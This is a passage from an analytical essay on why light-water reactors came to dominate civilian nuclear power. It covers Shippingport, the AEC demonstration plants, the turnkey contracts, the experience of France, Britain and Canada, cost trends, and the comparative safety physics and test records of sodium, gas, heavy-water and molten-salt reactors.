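| Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | 10.3 |

These figures only slightly favour light water. They show the boiling-water design as a tenth of a mill cheaper than the fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. The pressurized-water type that the Commission had decided to build came third. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 mills might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

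The Commission's own ranking was much worse for that type. In response to a request from Congress, it drew up a five-year programme in early 1954, choosing five designs for development from a field of perhaps 80 or more. It listed them by long-term economic promise, as Davis recounts, in this order:

1. Homogeneous reactor, in which the fuel is dissolved or suspended in a liquid
2. Fast breeder
3. Boiling-water reactor
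4. Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor
5. Pressurized-water reactor

The order of readiness was almost exactly the reverse. The Commission expected the pressurized-water and sodium-graphite reactors to be ready for large-scale testing within two or three years, the boiling-water reactor within five, and the other two later. The Joint Committee reported that pressurized water had "a poor long-term prospect for producing low-cost atomic power" but was the only design ready for full-scale construction.

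This is strong evidence for one part of Cowan's argument. The government's own experts expected this design to be the most expensive of the five in the long run, but the government went ahead with it because the Navy's demand had made it the most developed. The plan was to learn from this plant while work on the other four designs continued. This was a reasonable way to explore, but those designs would stay in contention only if they later received enough money and orders.

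The ranking is much weaker evidence that another design was better. The Commission's favourite, the homogeneous reactor, never got beyond experiments. Its high ranking was based on calculations about a machine nobody had built at full scale, and a design with little operating history may have undiscovered problems. The ranking also left out gas-graphite reactors, which Britain was already building.

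A later comparison did include them. J. A. Lane reviewed the estimates from the 1955 United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva and some later ones, covering gas-graphite, two kinds of light-water reactor and four other types. Cowan notes, in defence of the water reactors, that their estimates assumed fairly small plants. Engineers expected large plants to produce cheaper electricity, so this probably put light water at a disadvantage.

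These estimates were too weak to choose a reactor by, with margins of error as wide as Stern's and results that depended on the assumed plant size. As late as June 1957, the trade journal Nucleonics ran a debate on whether reactors should use natural or enriched uranium. The two speakers for enriched uranium included W. E. Shoupp of Westinghouse, whose reactors needed it, and the two for natural uranium included W. B. Lewis of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, whose reactors ran on it.

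### Building Shippingport

By then the American plant was nearly finished. Nine bidders had offered to be the Commission's partner, and the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh won easily. It offered to provide a site at Shippingport on the Ohio River, build the turbine plant at its own expense, contribute $5 million towards the reactor, and pay for the steam at a rate equivalent to 8 mills per kilowatt-hour. The Commission's staff valued the offer at more than $30 million over five years, compared with $24 million for the next best.

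To meet the Commission's deadline at the end of 1957, Rickover's engineers scaled up many of the main components from the Mark I submarine plant and took the steam pressure from the carrier studies. They changed the fuel because nobody wanted to tie up a large stock of weapons-grade uranium in a power station. Most of the core held natural uranium, around a small "seed" of highly enriched uranium that could be replaced separately.

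For the natural uranium fuel, the Westinghouse laboratory had studied metal alloys much more than uranium oxide. The alloys corroded badly in hot water. Rickover at first favoured them anyway, but at a meeting on 26 April 1955 he heard both sides, telephoned a metallurgist in Britain to check a point, and chose the oxide. Most American power reactors later used oxide fuel. Rickover abandoned the better-studied option once the evidence went against it, which makes it harder to describe the whole programme as sticking with whatever came first.

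During construction, the estimate for the nuclear part of the Shippingport plant rose from $37.7 million to $55 million, mostly because of labour and installation. The plant reached its full output of 60 megawatts on 23 December 1957, eight days before the deadline. Britain's Calder Hall, a pair of gas-graphite reactors that also made plutonium for weapons, had begun sending electricity to the national grid in October 1956.

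Rickover put Shippingport's operating costs at about 64 mills per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 6 for an average steam plant of the day. Shippingport was small and the first of its kind, so this figure is a poor guide to what later light-water plants would cost. But the plant ran reliably and adjusted to sudden changes in demand better than conventional stations did, which impressed American industry more than a low cost estimate would have.

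Engineers elsewhere could also study Shippingport in detail. Because the plant had no military use, the Commission could declassify everything about it, which it could not do for a plant that made plutonium for bombs. Westinghouse released thousands of technical reports, and hundreds of engineers attended seminars on the design in 1954 and 1955, before the plant was finished. In the six years after it opened, more than a hundred engineers and technicians from the United States and ten other countries trained on its pressurized-water reactor.

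## How did light water take over the civilian market?

When Shippingport reached full power in December 1957, few people in the industry expected a nuclear plant to undercut coal before the 1970s. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who had worked for the American and French atomic energy agencies, judged in their book *Light Water* (1978) that light water dominated the world market by the end of 1975 and that only the Canadian heavy-water design survived as possible competition. They thought the industry had fixed on one technology too early and then scaled it up too fast. *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a series on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes the book at length and disputes parts of it.

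The Navy's programme explains why light water was ahead in the United States in 1957, but not how it stayed ahead while the Atomic Energy Commission paid for other designs and Britain and France built reactors of their own.

### Thirteen demonstration plants

Congress changed the law in 1954 so that private companies could own reactors under licence. In January 1955 the Commission opened the Power Reactor Demonstration Program to persuade utilities to build them. In the first round the utilities paid for the plants, while the Commission contributed research and supplied uranium for seven years. The second round, opened that September, was for public utilities that wanted plants of less than 40 megawatts. The Commission paid for and owned the reactors in this round, and the utilities owned the rest of the plants. The third round, in 1957, was mainly for larger plants, on terms like those of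 the first.

*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, lists the plants that came out of the programme and the year each was finished or first ran.

| Round | Light-water plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| First (January 1955) | Dresden (1959), Yankee Rowe (1961) | Hallam, sodium-graphite (1962); Fermi 1, fast breeder (1963) |
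| Second (September 1955) | Elk River (1962), La Crosse (1967) | Piqua, organic-cooled (1963) |
| Third (January 1957) | Big Rock Point (1963), San Onofre (1967), Pathfinder (never in commercial service) | Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor, heavy-water (1963); Peach Bottom, helium-cooled (1967) |
| Modified third (August 1962) | Haddam Neck (1968) | None |

The companies behind Dresden withdrew from the programme during contract negotiations and paid for the plant themselves, which was an early sign that private money would go to light water.

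Eight of the thirteen plants used light water, but the Commission also pursued alternatives at smaller scale. In Gillespie and colleagues' list of experimental power reactors up to 1970, 14 of the 22 entries are other types, including reactors that used sodium, heavy water, organic liquids and molten salt. The homogeneous reactor, which the Commission had ranked first for long-term promise in 1954, ran as a series of experiments at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The third round invited proposals for a full homogeneous plant, but no utility built one.

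The alternatives did badly at the demonstration stage. Hallam, in Nebraska, was supposed to repeat the success of a smaller sodium-graphite reactor in California, but its engineers changed the design substantially. Equipment failed, construction fell behind, and the Commission gave up on sodium-graphite reactors in 1964. Piqua, in Ohio, used an oil-like organic liquid as both coolant and moderator. It first sustained a chain reaction in 1963, two years after construction finished, and the Commission ended its support for organic reactors the same year. Of two heavy-water projects in the third round, one lost its contract in 1961 because of delays and the other had operating problems. Fermi 1, near Detroit, had a partial meltdown in 1966.

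Gillespie and colleagues conclude that other reactor types failed in the United States primarily because light water "established the most economical and reliable operations" in the experiments and demonstrations. This is hard to dispute as a description of what happened. Dresden and Yankee Rowe were running while Hallam and Piqua were in trouble, and a utility executive would have been rash to order a sodium-graphite reactor in 1963.

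The record is less clear evidence about the designs themselves, because each alternative got about one attempt. One light-water plant also failed. Pathfinder, a boiling-water plant that tried to heat its steam further inside the core, never entered commercial service because the extra heating proved so difficult. Nobody concluded that boiling-water reactors did not work, since the programme had four others. When Hallam failed, there was no second plant of its design. This is close to the case of the government that drops a sound design after one unlucky trial, except that the Commission also favoured light water, which had years of naval work behind it. Argonne had also been testing boiling-water reactors in Idaho since 1953.

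In the last round, in August 1962, the Commission offered to pay up to 10% of the cost of large plants that used "proven technologies". Light-water plants were already operating at Yankee Rowe and Dresden. Of the five alternatives, only Piqua and perhaps Hallam were complete, and Piqua had not yet run. Rewarding proven designs may be sensible for a government that wants power stations soon, but here it also meant that the new money could only go to the design that had started first. Gillespie and colleagues themselves write that the Commission narrowed the field to light water before any commercial competition took place. Their account is therefore closer to Cowan's than it looks. Both accept that light water was more reliable by the early 1960s, and Cowan argues that the Navy's early work had made it so.

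### American loans and fuel in Europe

The United States was meanwhile exporting the design. In November 1958 it signed an agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy community formed by France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, aimed at building about 1,000 megawatts of American-type reactors in Europe by the end of 1963. The US Export-Import Bank would lend up to $135 million towards them. Utilities could use the loans only for reactor types that American developers had brought to an advanced stage, which in practice meant light water.

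Fuel was probably the more important part of the offer. Light-water reactors needed enriched uranium, which gave a European country in 1958 a strong reason to prefer the gas-graphite type. The United States, which had already built huge enrichment plants for its weapons, offered Euratom subsidized enriched fuel on long credit, with guarantees of its performance. A buyer that accepted no longer needed its own enrichment industry but came to depend on Washington for fuel.

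The first station in the joint programme was Garigliano, on the coast between Rome and Naples. Its Italian sponsors, working with the World Bank, had invited bids from makers of several reactor types, including British firms offering gas-graphite. They chose a 150-megawatt boiling-water reactor from General Electric. This was one of the first open contests between light water and gas-graphite outside the countries that had invented them. Engineering was not the only factor, because the cost of electricity from the American design depended on a fuel price that the American government set. Italy did not treat the result as final, and in the same period it also bought a British gas-graphite station at Latina and a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor at Trino Vercellese.

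The agreement fell well short of its target, producing only three stations: Garigliano, Gundremmingen in Bavaria, and Chooz, which French and Belgian utilities built together near their border. In Arthur's model, three early purchases would shift the odds without settling the market, and something like that seems to have happened. European manufacturers took out American licences and learned to build light-water plants. Chooz gave French engineers a working pressurized-water reactor while their government was still committed to gas-graphite reactors.

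### The turnkey contracts

In December 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light announced that General Electric would build it a nuclear station, Oyster Creek, that would produce cheaper electricity than a coal plant. No government money was involved. General Electric sold the station under a turnkey contract, meaning that it would deliver a finished plant at a fixed price and pay for any overrun. Westinghouse soon offered the same terms.

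The two companies stopped selling on these terms in mid-1966. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 turnkey plants and explain that other sources count 13 because one contract capped the price instead of fixing it. Two of the 14, San Onofre and Haddam Neck, also received help from the demonstration programme. By the usual estimates, the manufacturers together lost nearly a billion dollars on the turnkey plants.

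The turnkey contracts still had the effect the companies wanted. Utilities placed another 44 orders in the year and a half after the turnkey offers ended, with the buyer now carrying the risk of cost overruns. General Electric and Westinghouse became the leading suppliers, and their reactors still provide about 80% of American nuclear capacity. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox won orders in the following years for pressurized-water plants based on Westinghouse's design. Of the 14 companies that had tried to become reactor makers, only these four survived, and all of them sold light-water reactors.

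This resembles Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in, in which the owner of the better technology outbids its rivals with early discounts. But the companies developing sodium-graphite and organic reactors could not have absorbed losses of this size, and Gillespie and colleagues say the same of the other firms that wanted to enter the business. General Electric and Westinghouse were also very large companies that already sold utilities their turbines and generators. The size of the subsidy is therefore much better evidence of who could afford one than of which reactor had the best prospects.

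AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, instead emphasizes the financial protection that utilities received. American utilities were regulated monopolies, and state regulators let them earn a return on the capital they invested, so a utility that built an expensive plant could usually expect its customers to pay for it. AIER describes this as a de facto insurance policy for utilities that bought an experimental technology. It also credits the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped a plant owner's liability for an accident. Both companies had told Congress that they would not sell reactors without such a cap. These arrangements help explain why utilities bought so many reactors so quickly, but they do much less to explain why utilities bought light-water reactors, because a sodium-cooled plant would have had the same liability cap and the same treatment from state regulators.

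### Orders ran ahead of evidence

Between 1963 and 1975, American utilities ordered all the commercial reactors they would later complete. The first of these, Oyster Creek, did not start commercial operation until late 1969. By then about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants, and by the time the first full-scale plants of both light-water types were running, utilities had ordered about 70 gigawatts. In 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest one that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts. Engineers expected bigger plants to give cheaper power, as bigger coal plants had done, but nobody had yet run a nuclear plant large enough to check.

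Electricity demand was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade, so utilities had to order new plants of some kind. In 1974 the United States added 10.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, 17 years after Shippingport opened. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that natural gas took 49 years from its first commercial use to add 10 gigawatts in a year, and wind took 37.

These dates are a problem for half of their explanation. Light water may have been the most reliable design in the demonstrations, but commercial buyers could not have chosen it for the proven economy of full-scale plants, because none had been finished. Gillespie and colleagues similarly find that the market did not distinguish between manufacturers' designs, probably because real figures for construction and operation arrived only after utilities had ordered most of the plants. Buyers did have turnkey prices,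 but these were below cost, and buyers consistently underestimated what their own plants would cost.

In Arthur's model, earlier purchases raise the payoff for later buyers by improving the technology. In the late 1960s, earlier purchases mostly raised buyers' confidence. A utility could see that dozens of others had chosen light water and reasonably infer that they knew something, although those utilities were also watching each other. For a while, such a market can settle on one design as firmly as the market in Arthur's model, but with less assurance that the design is improving. It can also reverse once utilities learn what the plants actually cost.

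### France, Britain and Canada

In the United States, the naval head start, the demonstration results and the turnkey prices all favoured light water, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Comparison with three countries that began with other designs gives some indication.

France had developed gas-graphite reactors partly because they ran on natural uranium, which kept the country independent of American enrichment, and partly because they made plutonium. The French Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue with them, but Électricité de France, the state utility that would run them, came to prefer light water because it expected lower costs. President de Gaulle favoured the French design. He resigned in April 1969, and his successor's government dropped the design that November. The commission had sold its last gas-graphite plant to Spain in 1967, and ten years later, according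 to Bupp and Derian, no manufacturer offered that type of reactor.

French engineers had experience of both designs when they chose light water, which is a point in its favour. But the American prices that made it look cheap in the late 1960s were turnkey prices and estimates based on them. If those prices influenced the comparison, subsidies from General Electric and Westinghouse helped to close the largest market outside Britain for a rival reactor. France then built its pressurized-water reactors under a Westinghouse licence.

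Britain stuck with gas and graphite and had a much harder time. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor over American light water and ordered units of about 600 megawatts. The only one in existence was a 32-megawatt prototype at Windscale, so the designers were scaling up its output almost 19 times. American orders were also reckless, but the average one in 1968 was less than five times the size of the largest proven plant. Three groups of companies built the British stations to different detailed designs. Dungeness B, the first that Britain ordered, did not produce electricity until 1983.

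In 1974 the British government switched to a different home-grown type, which used heavy water as moderator and ordinary water as coolant. By 1977 that plan was collapsing as well, and the next orders went back to the advanced gas-cooled reactor. Britain is the best evidence against the idea that light water's rivals lacked only support, because the advanced gas-cooled reactor had government backing, a series of full-scale orders and a decade of Magnox experience to build on. Still, the scale-up and the divided construction effort would probably have damaged any reactor, and the record doesn't show how a more patient programme would have gone.

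Canada had such a programme. Its first heavy-water power reactor, of about 20 megawatts, began operating in 1962. A 200-megawatt plant at Douglas Point followed later in the decade, and units of about 500 megawatts started up at the Pickering station near Toronto from 1971. Douglas Point ran poorly in its first years and leaked expensive heavy water. An American demonstration plant with that record might well have ended development of the type, as Piqua's did for organic reactors. In Canada, one government company designed the reactors and one provincial utility bought most of them, and both continued with the design.

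Heavy-water reactors worked well in Canada while the Americans were giving up on them, so the American failures were poor evidence against the type. This supports Cowan on the point where the demonstration programme is weakest. Canada's success shows that a committed buyer could sustain a second design and make it reliable, but not that heavy water was better than light water. But Canada was left outside the larger market, where suppliers and operators could share what they learned.

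### Did reactors get cheaper with experience?

Cowan's explanation relies on increasing returns, the most familiar kind being a fall in cost as builders gain experience. Reactor makers kept improving their designs throughout the 1960s and 1970s, for example by using fewer cooling loops and strengthening containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Running costs also looked good. In a 1975 trade survey, 24 utilities said their nuclear plants had saved customers more than $750 million in 1974, though oil prices were very high that year and the utilities were reporting on their own investments.

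Construction costs rose instead. Gillespie and colleagues find that the average cost, after inflation, was 440% higher for plants begun in 1974 and 1975 than for those begun in 1966 and 1967. They also give an average rise of 14% a year over the same period, which would only about triple the cost, so the exact size of the increase is doubtful, though costs clearly rose. Their averages for the two main manufacturers, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity, show the increase.

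| Manufacturer | Demonstration plants | Turnkey plants | Plants before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident | Plants after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 3,103 | 1,133 | 1,363 | 5,971 |
| Westinghouse | 4,928 | 1,233 | 1,454 | 4,094 |

Much of the fall in unit cost from the demonstration plants to the turnkey plants came from building larger plants. The turnkey figures also probably record what the utilities paid and leave out the manufacturers' losses. Even so, the fall looks like rapid learning, and it may have encouraged buyers at the time.

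A 1986 study by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, shows why building larger plants did not save money. It used regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. If two plants took equally long to build, the one with twice the capacity cost about a third less per kilowatt, as engineers had expected. But doubling the capacity also made construction take about 66% longer, which raised costs. Together, these effects made a plant of twice the size roughly 25% more expensive per kilowatt. That figure is approximate, because the regression for construction time explains only about 30% of the variation. Still, it is an increase, and utilities were counting on a decrease when they ordered plants several times larger than any they had seen.

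The same study found no statistically significant benefit, in either cost or construction time, from hiring a more experienced outside contractor. One likely reason is that experience was so scattered. Of the 61 American utilities that bought reactors, 31 bought only one, and only seven managed their own construction. Safety rules also changed while plants were being built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s, required changes even to half-built plants after Three Mile Island. Learning may have lowered costs while the new rules raised them by more, but the cost records show only the net effect.

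The rising cost of light water did not send utilities back to sodium or heavy water, though it should have if American reactors had followed Arthur's example with diminishing returns. This is not surprising, because most of what raised the cost would have affected any reactor. A sodium-cooled plant would also have faced stricter safety rules, inexperienced utilities and high interest rates, and it would have needed newly trained operators and new suppliers. A design stays in place because of its advantage over the alternatives for the next buyer, and light water could keep that advantage even as it became less competitive with coal.

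This makes Cowan's argument consistent with the cost figures, but it also changes the argument. Light water's lead came less from cheaper construction, for which there is little evidence, than from advantages that other designs would have had to build up from scratch, such as trained engineers, a fuel industry and regulators who knew the type. Utilities that lost faith in light water could also stop buying reactors altogether. They ordered only nine after 1975 and cancelled every one.

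## Were the abandoned reactors better or safer?

Customers kept buying light-water reactors as the plants grew more expensive, so their popularity is poor evidence that they were the better design. Cowan compared reactors by load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. In Cowan's figures, the average was 63% for light-water and gas-graphite reactors and 73% for heavy-water reactors. Cowan also put the cost of power from Pickering, a Canadian heavy-water station, at about 75% of the cost from Zion 2, an American pressurized light-water unit.

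### Running records and costs

A nuclear plant costs nearly as much idle as running, because most of the expense is construction. Spreading the same fixed cost over 73 units of electricity instead of 63 makes each unit about 14% cheaper. Some of the heavy-water reactors' lead came from their design, since operators have to shut down a light-water reactor to refuel it.

Cowan still wrote that nobody could prove light-water reactors inferior. Canada's reactors alone cannot show how the heavy-water design would have developed if a worldwide industry had built it. The comparison of Pickering with Zion 2 also covers only one pair of plants. Ontario's utility was publicly owned and borrowed with a provincial guarantee, while Zion's owner had to pay shareholders, so part of the 25% difference may come from financing.

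Much of the gap later disappeared. Lyman's *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (2021) reports that American light-water plants raised their average capacity factor from 50% to 90% over three decades, ending far above the heavy-water average that impressed Cowan. In 1997, after a review found serious failings in how the utility that ran Pickering managed and maintained its reactors, the utility took seven of them out of service, including Pickering's four oldest, two of which never ran again.

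The American improvement weakens Cowan's evidence that light water was inferior, but it also supports his theory, because operators plainly learned to keep finished plants running, even though construction costs showed little benefit from experience. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, treats those three decades as a warning against expecting a new type of reactor to become reliable quickly. It is also hard to judge an abandoned design by its early load factors, because light water's were poor at first too.

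Sodium-cooled fast reactors look worse on cost. Lyman cites studies that put their construction cost 25% to 75% above that of light-water plants, and a historical review that found demonstration plants typically cost more than twice as much as light-water plants of the same period. Experience would presumably have narrowed this gap. But a sodium-cooled plant needs an extra loop of sodium between the radioactive sodium in the core and the water in the steam generators, because sodium and water react violently if a pipe leaks. It also needs systems to detect leaks and put out fires, and inspectors cannot see through the coolant. Much of this expense comes from the chemistry of sodium, so building more plants would not remove it.

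Breeders were supposed to save a lot of money on fuel, because many planners once expected uranium to be scarce. According to a 2013 Nuclear Energy Agency study, which Lyman cites, recycling plutonium through fast reactors would be economical only if uranium cost $270 to $300 a kilogram. In February 2021 the price was about $77. Cheap uranium also reduced the value of the smaller fuel savings from heavy-water reactors.

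The only recent cost comparison for a high-temperature gas reactor comes from China's HTR-PM, which began commercial operation in December 2023. Its developers say its power costs about 20% more than power from commercial pressurized-water plants, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*. That is a modest gap for the first plant of its kind in a country where 45 reactors have entered commercial operation since 2010, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German reactor-safety organisation GRS. But the 20% figure comes from developers who want to build more of these reactors, and they expect mass production to close the gap.

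### Why a light-water core is hard to cool

Unlike the argument about cost, the argument that other designs are safer in accidents rests on physics as well as on records. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat. At the decay-heat rates given earlier, it still makes nearly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 45 an hour later. In an open pool, 45 megawatts would boil away about 20 litres of water every second. If pumps stop replacing that water, steam eventually surrounds the fuel and carries heat away poorly.

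How fast the fuel then heats up depends mainly on power density, the heat produced in each cubic metre of core. The HTR-PM produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, roughly one-thirtieth as much as a pressurized-water reactor. Each cubic metre of its core also contains about a tonne of graphite, which absorbs roughly 1.7 megajoules for each degree of warming. An hour after shutdown, decay heat would warm this graphite by about 100°C an hour if no heat escaped. A dry light-water core has thirty times the heat and somewhat less material to absorb it, so the same rough calculation gives more than 1°C a second.

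The Chinese core has time to lose its heat by conduction and radiation to the vessel wall and then to a passive cooling system outside. But a core produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface. Doubling a core's width and height gives it eight times the heat but only four times the surface. Reactors with this kind of safety therefore have to be small. The HTR-PM's two reactors each produce only 250 megawatts of heat, and matching one large light-water reactor would take about twelve of them.

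The compactness that suited submarines also makes a light-water core hard to cool when pumps fail, so in this respect the Navy did leave the civilian design with a disadvantage.

Pressure adds to the difficulty. Water in a pressurized-water reactor is far above its normal boiling point, and if a large pipe breaks, much of it flashes to steam within seconds. Engineers call this a blowdown, and light-water plants need emergency systems to replace the lost water. In *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype*, a review by the laboratory that ran the American experimental sodium reactor EBR-II, Sackett (1996) points out that sodium does not need high pressure and so has no blowdown. Helium is under pressure, so a break would release it, but it cannot boil, and the graphite continues to absorb heat after the gas has gone.

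Water has an advantage over sodium, however, because the chain reaction stops when the water is lost. In a large sodium-cooled reactor, bubbles in the coolant usually increase the power (a positive void coefficient), because neutrons then collide with fewer sodium atoms, lose less energy and release more new neutrons when they split plutonium. A small core can avoid this because more neutrons escape from it when the sodium thins out. A large core can be designed to leak more neutrons, but this reduces its ability to make new fuel, which is the main reason for building one.

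Designs also differ in how they contain pressure. A light-water reactor has its core in one thick steel vessel, and its emergency cooling could not keep the core cool if that vessel split open. Regulators rely on careful manufacture and inspection to make such a split extremely unlikely. A CANDU reactor contains the pressure in several hundred separate tubes, which run through a tank of cool heavy water that can absorb some heat in an emergency. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors use thick concrete vessels held in compression by many steel cables, so a few cables can fail without the vessel bursting.

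A pressure tube burst at Pickering in August 1983. The operators shut the reactor down without needing emergency cooling, and the utility later replaced the tubes in all four of the oldest units. One broken tube is much less dangerous than a broken vessel, but a reactor with hundreds of tubes has hundreds of places where something can break. The CANDU design also has a positive void coefficient, which is why it needs two independent fast shutdown systems.

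### Weinberg's warning

Alvin Weinberg understood these weaknesses early. He was among the first to propose a reactor cooled and moderated by pressurized water, and he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973. He worried about the size of newer reactors. Shippingport generated 60 megawatts of electricity, and an hour after shutdown its core would still produce three or four megawatts of decay heat. Engineers could reasonably expect a strong containment building to hold even a melted core of that size. In the mid-1960s, manufacturers were selling plants more than ten times as large.

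A task force of the Atomic Energy Commission, led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge, reported in 1967 that a melted core in a light-water plant might break through its containment. Safety would then depend on emergency cooling working the first time it was needed. In 1972 the Commission held public hearings on its rules for emergency cooling, and some Oak Ridge engineers testified that they doubted the evidence behind the rules. The Commission tightened them at the end of 1973.

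Weinberg lost his job during the same period. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the Commission and had previously worked for Rickover, had little patience with Oak Ridge's doubts. Weinberg later recalled that Chet Holifield, a senior member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. He left Oak Ridge at the end of 1973.

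Weinberg favoured the molten-salt reactor, which the Commission stopped funding early in 1973. By then the Commission was putting most of its development money into another design, the sodium-cooled fast breeder, so molten salt lost out to sodium. This does not fit well with the common account in which the light-water industry removed a man with a better reactor. Weinberg also had an interest in the outcome, since molten salt was his own laboratory's project. His warning shows that informed people inside the government knew about the hazard of large light-water cores while utilities were still ordering them, but it is much weaker evidence that a safer reactor was ready.

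The evidence for molten salt came from the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, which Oak Ridge ran from 1965 to 1969. It produced about 8 megawatts of heat and no electricity. The fuel salt expanded as it warmed, which slowed the reaction. A plug of frozen salt, kept cold by fans, closed the drain beneath the reactor. If the power failed, the fans would stop, the plug would melt, and the fuel would drain into tanks that let its heat escape. The reactor ran for the equivalent of about a year and a half at full power, first on uranium-235 and later on uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium.

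This was a good record for an experiment, but a later examination found small cracks in the metal that had held the salt. In 1994 engineers discovered that uranium had migrated out of the stored fuel salt into pipes and a filter, which led to a long and expensive cleanup. Lyman notes that a large plant would also have to trap and store radioactive gases, because a molten-salt reactor releases them continually, while solid fuel keeps most of them inside. He adds that if cooling stopped, the liquid fuel could heat up enough to destroy the reactor within minutes. The drain is supposed to prevent that, but nobody has tested one on a reactor of commercial size.

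### Switching off the cooling

Operators of sodium and helium reactors have gone further and deliberately cut off the cooling of reactors at power.

| Test | Heat output at start | What the operators stopped | Control rods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II, loss of flow, 3 April 1986 | 62.5 MW | Sodium flow through the core | Stayed out |
| EBR-II, loss of heat removal, 3 April 1986 | 62.5 MW | Sodium flow to the steam generators | Stayed out |
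| HTR-PM, August and September 2023 | 200 MW in each reactor | Helium blowers and feedwater pumps | Went in |
| HTTR, Japan, 27 March 2024 | 30 MW | All helium circulators | Stayed out |

EBR-II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, produced about 20 megawatts of electricity. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) describes two years of preparation, including 19 loss-of-flow tests at rising power. In the hardest one, operators started at full power, bypassed the circuits that would normally have inserted the control rods, and cut the electricity to the pumps. Sodium flow fell faster than power, so the sodium got hotter. The core expanded as it warmed, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction faded. Natural circulation then carried away the remaining heat. Temperatures settled near their normal operating level within ten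 minutes, according to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor.

In the second test that day, the operators stopped sending heat to the steam generators. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42°C, the structures around the core expanded, and the reactor shut itself down. Sackett calls the two tests "remarkable for being unremarkable". Charles Till, who led Argonne's reactor programme, noted in *The Integral Fast Reactor* that Chernobyl exploded 23 days later, and the contrast brought the tests national attention.

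Lyman thinks the tests prove much less than their admirers claim, and the dispute is about how quickly the pumps stop. The reaction slows as the core expands, which takes time, so the coolant must keep flowing until then. The engineers modified the controls to keep each pump connected to its heavy motor-generator, which kept the pump turning for about 95 seconds after the power went off. They calculated that the hottest fuel casing could reach 802°C in the full-power blackout test, allowing for uncertainty. With a 300-second slowdown, the figure was 672°C. The normal limit for an event of this kind was 715°C, and they ran furnace tests on the fuel to justify a higher limit for the blackout test.

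Planchon and colleagues concede much of this. Their analysis found that if the pumps had stopped quickly at high power, only the control rods would have kept temperatures within limits, so they installed a backup shutdown circuit. They also cut power to the motors that withdraw the control rods, because withdrawing one rod at the wrong moment could have overwhelmed the natural slowing of the reaction. A small auxiliary pump ran on batteries throughout the blackout test, but batteries can also be lost in an accident, as most were at Fukushima when the tsunami hit.

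Lyman's stronger objection is that EBR-II was small and used highly enriched uranium, so losing sodium reduced its power. A commercial reactor several times larger, especially one running on plutonium, would usually have a positive void coefficient, meaning that losing sodium would raise its power. Planchon and colleagues answer that the helpful expansion effects are typical of metal-fuelled reactors of all sizes. That may be true while the sodium stays liquid. In 1994 the American regulator calculated what would happen in PRISM, a larger sodium-cooled design from General Electric, if every pump seized and the control rods failed to go in. It found that the sodium would begin to boil after about 14 seconds and that the power would triple by 26 seconds, when it stopped the calculation. Such a combination of failures is improbable, but only a test could show how a large core would behave, and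 nobody has run one.

The evidence for having solved the problem of decay heat is stronger for the gas reactors. At the HTR-PM, the operators switched off the power supply to one reactor and, a month later, to the other. Both reactors cooled down naturally, without emergency cooling. The loss of power was similar to the one at Fukushima, and the plant was already selling electricity when the tests took place.

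The control rods went in during the Chinese HTR-PM tests, so those tests checked the reactor's cooling but not its ability to shut itself down. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, tested that ability on a smaller helium reactor, the HTTR. With the circulators off and the rods held out, the reactor's power fell to about zero. No test has combined these two conditions in a commercial-sized reactor at its rated power. The HTR-PM tests were run at 80% of rated output.

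GRS accepts the Chinese result but objects to calling the whole plant "inherently safe". The operators kept the helium under control during the tests, and the claim that the core would also survive a loss of helium rests on calculation. Air entering the core could corrode or burn the graphite, although GRS thinks significant early damage would take two leaks at once. Water entering from the steam generator, which runs at higher pressure than the helium, could speed up the nuclear reaction and corrode the graphite. The plant has no pressure-tight containment like that of a light-water reactor and relies on the coated fuel particles to hold in radioactive material. Lyman reports that engineers in Idaho stopped one test of such fuel early because it was releasing too much radioactive material.

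### Accidents in the other designs

On 5 June 1953, eleven days before the commissioners assigned him to build a power station, Rickover wrote a memorandum contrasting academic reactors with practical ones. An academic reactor, he wrote, is simple, small, cheap and quick to build, and needs little development, but it exists only as a study. A practical reactor is under construction, late, expensive and complicated, and it needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial parts. Rickover had a practical reactor to defend, and his comparison would count against any new design. Even so, the history of the alternatives supports his view more often than not.

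A minor part, a piece of zirconium plate, damaged the core of the Fermi 1 breeder. Designers had added plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel late in the project as a safety measure, to spread out the fuel if it ever melted. On 5 October 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of sodium into part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Operators noticed odd readings and shut the reactor down, and very little radioactive material escaped. The plant took four years to restart and closed for good in 1972.

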